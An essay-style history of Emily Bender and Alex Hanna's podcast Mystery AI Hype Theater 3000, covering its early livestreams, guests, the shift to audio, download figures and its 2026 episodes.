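Bender and Hanna scheduled the second and third streams only to finish the essay. By then they were having too much fun to stop, as they wrote in their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, and there was plenty more hype to read. They also thought they could learn from guests, so they invited three to the fourth stream, on 26 October 2022.

### Three guests and an octopus

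In the stream recorded as *Is AI Art Actually 'Art'?* (2022), Bender and Hanna discussed AI art using a New York Times article by Kevin Roose about an AI-generated picture that had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. Hanna started alone because Bender was late. She put an angry octopus in Bender's place and flipped it to a happy one when Bender arrived. The octopus comes from Bender's paper with Koller, in which an octopus listens in on an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages without knowing what they are about.

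Johnathan Flowers, a philosopher at California State University, Northridge, argued that a work of art communicates someone's experience, and that these pictures did not. He compared the image generator to "a really sophisticated paintbrush being wielded inexpertly". Jennifer Lena of Columbia University's Teachers College, who studies how things come to count as art, said that artists always work in communities that supply them with materials, ideas and collaborators. She thought the prize picture came from outside any such community, and agreed with Flowers that it was not art.

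Negar Rostamzadeh, a researcher at Google and a former colleague of Hanna's, disagreed in part. She pointed out that some people had once refused to call photography art. She also described an artist, raised in the United States, who had used image generators to tell the story of her family in Saudi Arabia and of women whom Western histories leave out. That work seems to pass Flowers's test, since it communicates an experience, and he had acknowledged that an artist might use the tools well. Bender responded to the photography comparison by saying that taking a picture of a painting in a museum doesn't make the photographer an artist, and that asking a program for something in a painter's style may be similar. But she said someone who gets very good at writing prompts and choosing from the results might have an artist's intention.

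This was a better discussion than the hosts could have had alone, because one of the guests knew the tools and partly defended them. The episode description refers to "a panel of artists and researchers", but all three guests were researchers, and Rostamzadeh herself said that artists who had used the tools for years should be involved. Bender thanked the guests for raising the level after three episodes of her and Hanna "dogging on stuff". The show has regularly had guests since then, including Margaret Mitchell, who had suggested the format, and Timnit Gebru, who joined Hanna for an episode on a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen.

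### Fresh AI Hell, and Galactica

On 9 November the hosts discussed an essay contest held by the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. His exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy two days later. On the same stream they introduced a closing segment of short items called "What in the Fresh AI Hell?", now Fresh AI Hell. Hanna suggested it might need a theme song and hummed a few notes. This grew into a routine in which Bender sets a scene and Hanna improvises a sketch or a song. Hanna has played a demon bringing coffee to a meeting in hell and led the chants at a demons' picket line. The hosts later released a 40-minute compilation of these performances.

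The segment covers items that do not deserve an hour. As an example, Bender showed Hendrix a technology consultant's post proposing to change Einstein's equation to E = mc² + AI. "There's nothing to deconstruct," Hanna said. "This just sucks." That response is fair for the equation, but many other items concern medicine, policing or the courts, where a critic would need to look something up. In an April 2026 episode made up entirely of Fresh AI Hell, the hosts covered more than 30 items in under 56 minutes. Less than two minutes per item leaves them time to mock a headline but hardly any to check the story behind it.

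They have plenty of material. Bender keeps a spreadsheet of links, and *Fresh AI Hell, Wrapped* (Hanna, Muldowney and Bender, 2025) lists 1,149 items published that year, of which the show had discussed 190. Not all of the items are hype. Bender's most common label for them was "Accountability/Good pushback", which she gave to 133.

The sixth stream, on 23 November 2022, was about Galactica, a language model that Meta had trained on scientific papers and offered as a tool for researchers. Meta took the public demo down within three days, after users got it to write confident nonsense in the style of a scientific article. DAIR's episode notes describe Galactica as a "bullshit science paper generator". The hosts also responded to the model's defenders and asked where AI could help scientific research.

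OpenAI released ChatGPT a week later. The two hosts had already made six streams, and they did not devote one to ChatGPT until the eighth. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, starts its introduction of them with the chatbot's launch, which can make the show look like a response to ChatGPT. Bender told Hendrix that ChatGPT had mainly changed the audience, because the general public had joined an argument about AI hype that researchers had been having among themselves.

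### Making it work without pictures

A few streams later, the hosts noticed the recordings were getting "some traction" and decided an audio podcast would probably reach many more people. DAIR's support allowed them to hire Christie Taylor, a radio producer and friend of Hanna's, to produce it. They commissioned theme music from Toby Menon and a logo from Naomi Pleasure-Park.

Taylor's first job was to turn the old streams, some with poor sound, into what the newsletter calls "passable podcasts". She seems to have cut little. The audio version of the first episode runs 44 minutes and 58 seconds, nearly two minutes longer than the video, and the audio versions of the second and third are each more than a minute longer than their videos. New openings and closing credits probably account for the extra time.

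The streams had begun abruptly, so the hosts recorded an introduction for each. In the one for the AI art episode, they give the episode number and original date, name the guests and warn that the discussion gets philosophical almost immediately. Then the old recording starts and Hanna welcomes everyone again. At the end, the hosts name the guests again, thank the people who worked on the show and ask for donations to DAIR.

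The livestream format relied on viewers seeing the artifact while the hosts discussed it, which podcast listeners cannot do. They hear only the passages that are read aloud and have to trust the hosts about the surrounding text. The podcast partly makes up for this with a transcript of each episode and notes that link to many of the sources, which help listeners check whether a quotation is fair.

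The dates in DAIR's podcast feed show how long each stream had waited:

| Episode | Main subject | Streamed | Audio released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agüera y Arcas's essay | 31 August 2022 | 31 May 2023 | 273 days |
| 2 | The essay, continued | 6 September 2022 | 19 June 2023 | 286 days |
| 3 | The essay, concluded | 23 September 2022 | 19 June 2023 | 269 days |
| 4 | AI art | 26 October 2022 | 2 July 2023 | 249 days |
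| 5 | The Future Fund | 9 November 2022 | 11 July 2023 | 244 days |
| 6 | Galactica | 23 November 2022 | 17 July 2023 | 236 days |
| 7 | Ways of testing AI | 12 December 2022 | 26 July 2023 | 226 days |

The first episode therefore came out exactly nine months late, and the hosts released seven episodes in eight weeks. Listeners that summer heard Bender and Hanna discuss Bankman-Fried's charity as if it were still operating, when he was already awaiting trial. The hosts also did not yet know, when they recorded these episodes, that they had a series. Bender told Hendrix that in the later episodes "we're constantly surprised that we're still doing it".

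The hosts still livestream their recordings on Twitch, now on DAIR's own channel, and post the video on PeerTube. Viewers still make jokes in the chat, and the hosts read them out for the podcast audience. When Hanna ran out of names for demons in one sketch, a viewer suggested "Be-ELIZA-bub", after ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s.

### Who produced the early episodes?

The current online credits are likely to mislead anyone looking up who produced the early episodes. The web page for the AI art episode and the feed's notes for the other early episodes credit Ozzy Llinas Goodman as producer. But in the transcript on the AI art episode's page, hosts Bender and Hanna close by thanking Christie Taylor, and an older copy of the notes for their first episode also names Taylor.

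Goodman is a later producer. The notes for every episode end with the same block of links and credits, which somebody evidently updated across the whole back catalogue. That would also explain why episodes from 2022 now advertise a book from 2025. In the older copy, the book "comes out in May", so the block still included Taylor's name in the months before publication. The spoken credits are a safer source for who produced a particular episode.

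### Downloads and the book

Bender and Hanna published *The AI Con*, a guide to resisting the industry's hype, on 13 May 2025. Four months later, on the show's third birthday, they announced that the podcast had passed 250,000 downloads. About half of those, 124,000, came in less than nine months of 2025, compared with roughly 94,000 in all of 2024, so the monthly rate had nearly doubled.

Hanna gave the book some of the credit, saying that the statistics looked different before and after it came out. This is plausible, especially as the hosts had promoted it on many other podcasts. The book launch was the most popular episode of 2025, according to Hanna and colleagues. But the hosts did not publish monthly figures, and the public was also hearing more about AI that year, so it is hard to say how much of the growth was due to the book. The hosts said at the launch that the podcast had also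 made the book much easier to write.

A quarter of a million downloads is about 4,000 per episode, far more than the seven viewers Bender counted at the start of the third stream. The figures come from the hosts, and downloads count files rather than listeners. A new fan who downloads every episode adds more than 60 to the total, and an app may download an episode that nobody plays.

Download counts also don't measure whether the podcast changes anyone's mind. In their newsletter, the hosts said perhaps their biggest joy was bringing together people who had felt alone in seeing through AI hype. Those listeners mostly agreed with them already. Better evidence of influence would be teachers putting episodes on their syllabi, which the hosts report in the newsletter, or listeners sending the show to decision-makers, which Hanna had told Bender about by 2023. The hosts have not named a decision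 that changed as a result.

### Replies from the people they criticised

In 2023 Hanna could think of one target who had responded. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as an early and incomplete version of a generally intelligent system. It took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 public statement, signed by 52 people, that supported claims in *The Bell Curve* about race and IQ. Hanna told Hendrix that the lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, had got in touch, mostly about removing the citation. She was not satisfied, because the paper still relied on a tradition of measuring intelligence that she traces to eugenics.

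Bender said she could not claim that the stream had caused the change, because she had also been "making noise about it on Twitter". Apart from that, she had received little pushback about the stream, and far more about the Stochastic Parrots paper. She expected more pushback about the show once the podcast found a larger audience.

Bubeck eventually answered Bender in person. By March 2025 he was working at OpenAI, and Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Upcoming talks & events* (2025) announced that the two would hold a debate at the Computer History Museum in California on whether language models really understand. Unlike a typical episode of the show, a debate gives the other side a chance to object.

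### The show in 2026

The podcast now comes out about every two weeks. DAIR released eleven episodes between 24 June and 24 November 2026, most a little under an hour long. The wait between recording and release has shrunk to between one and six weeks, and was eight days for the two November episodes. The 1 June show is episode 80 in the notes, and nine more have followed, which makes about 89. A few specials, such as the book launch, have no number.

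Most artifacts are still texts. DAIR's 2026 episode with the writer and researcher Nathalie Maréchal returns to the original model "with a rare video artifact", according to its notes.

On 30 April 2026 the hosts recorded in the same room for the first time, before an audience in Brooklyn. The podcast's *Anthropic Imagines a Very Special Boy* (2026) is about Anthropic's "moral education" for chatbots, a subject close to that of the essay that started the show. The hosts called Anthropic's claims absurd, which is too strong if it means that such teaching has no effect. Kutasov and colleagues found the next month that some of it improved how models behaved.

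The autumn episodes cover a wider range of subjects. In September the guest was Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media, a Native Hawaiian who develops language technology that Indigenous communities control themselves. Hanna had raised the question on the third stream of who may use such communities' knowledge. In October two labour organisers discussed unions in the technology industry. The journalist Shireen Ahmed joined an episode about AI in sport, which comes just before the November show on the Democrats in DAIR's list.
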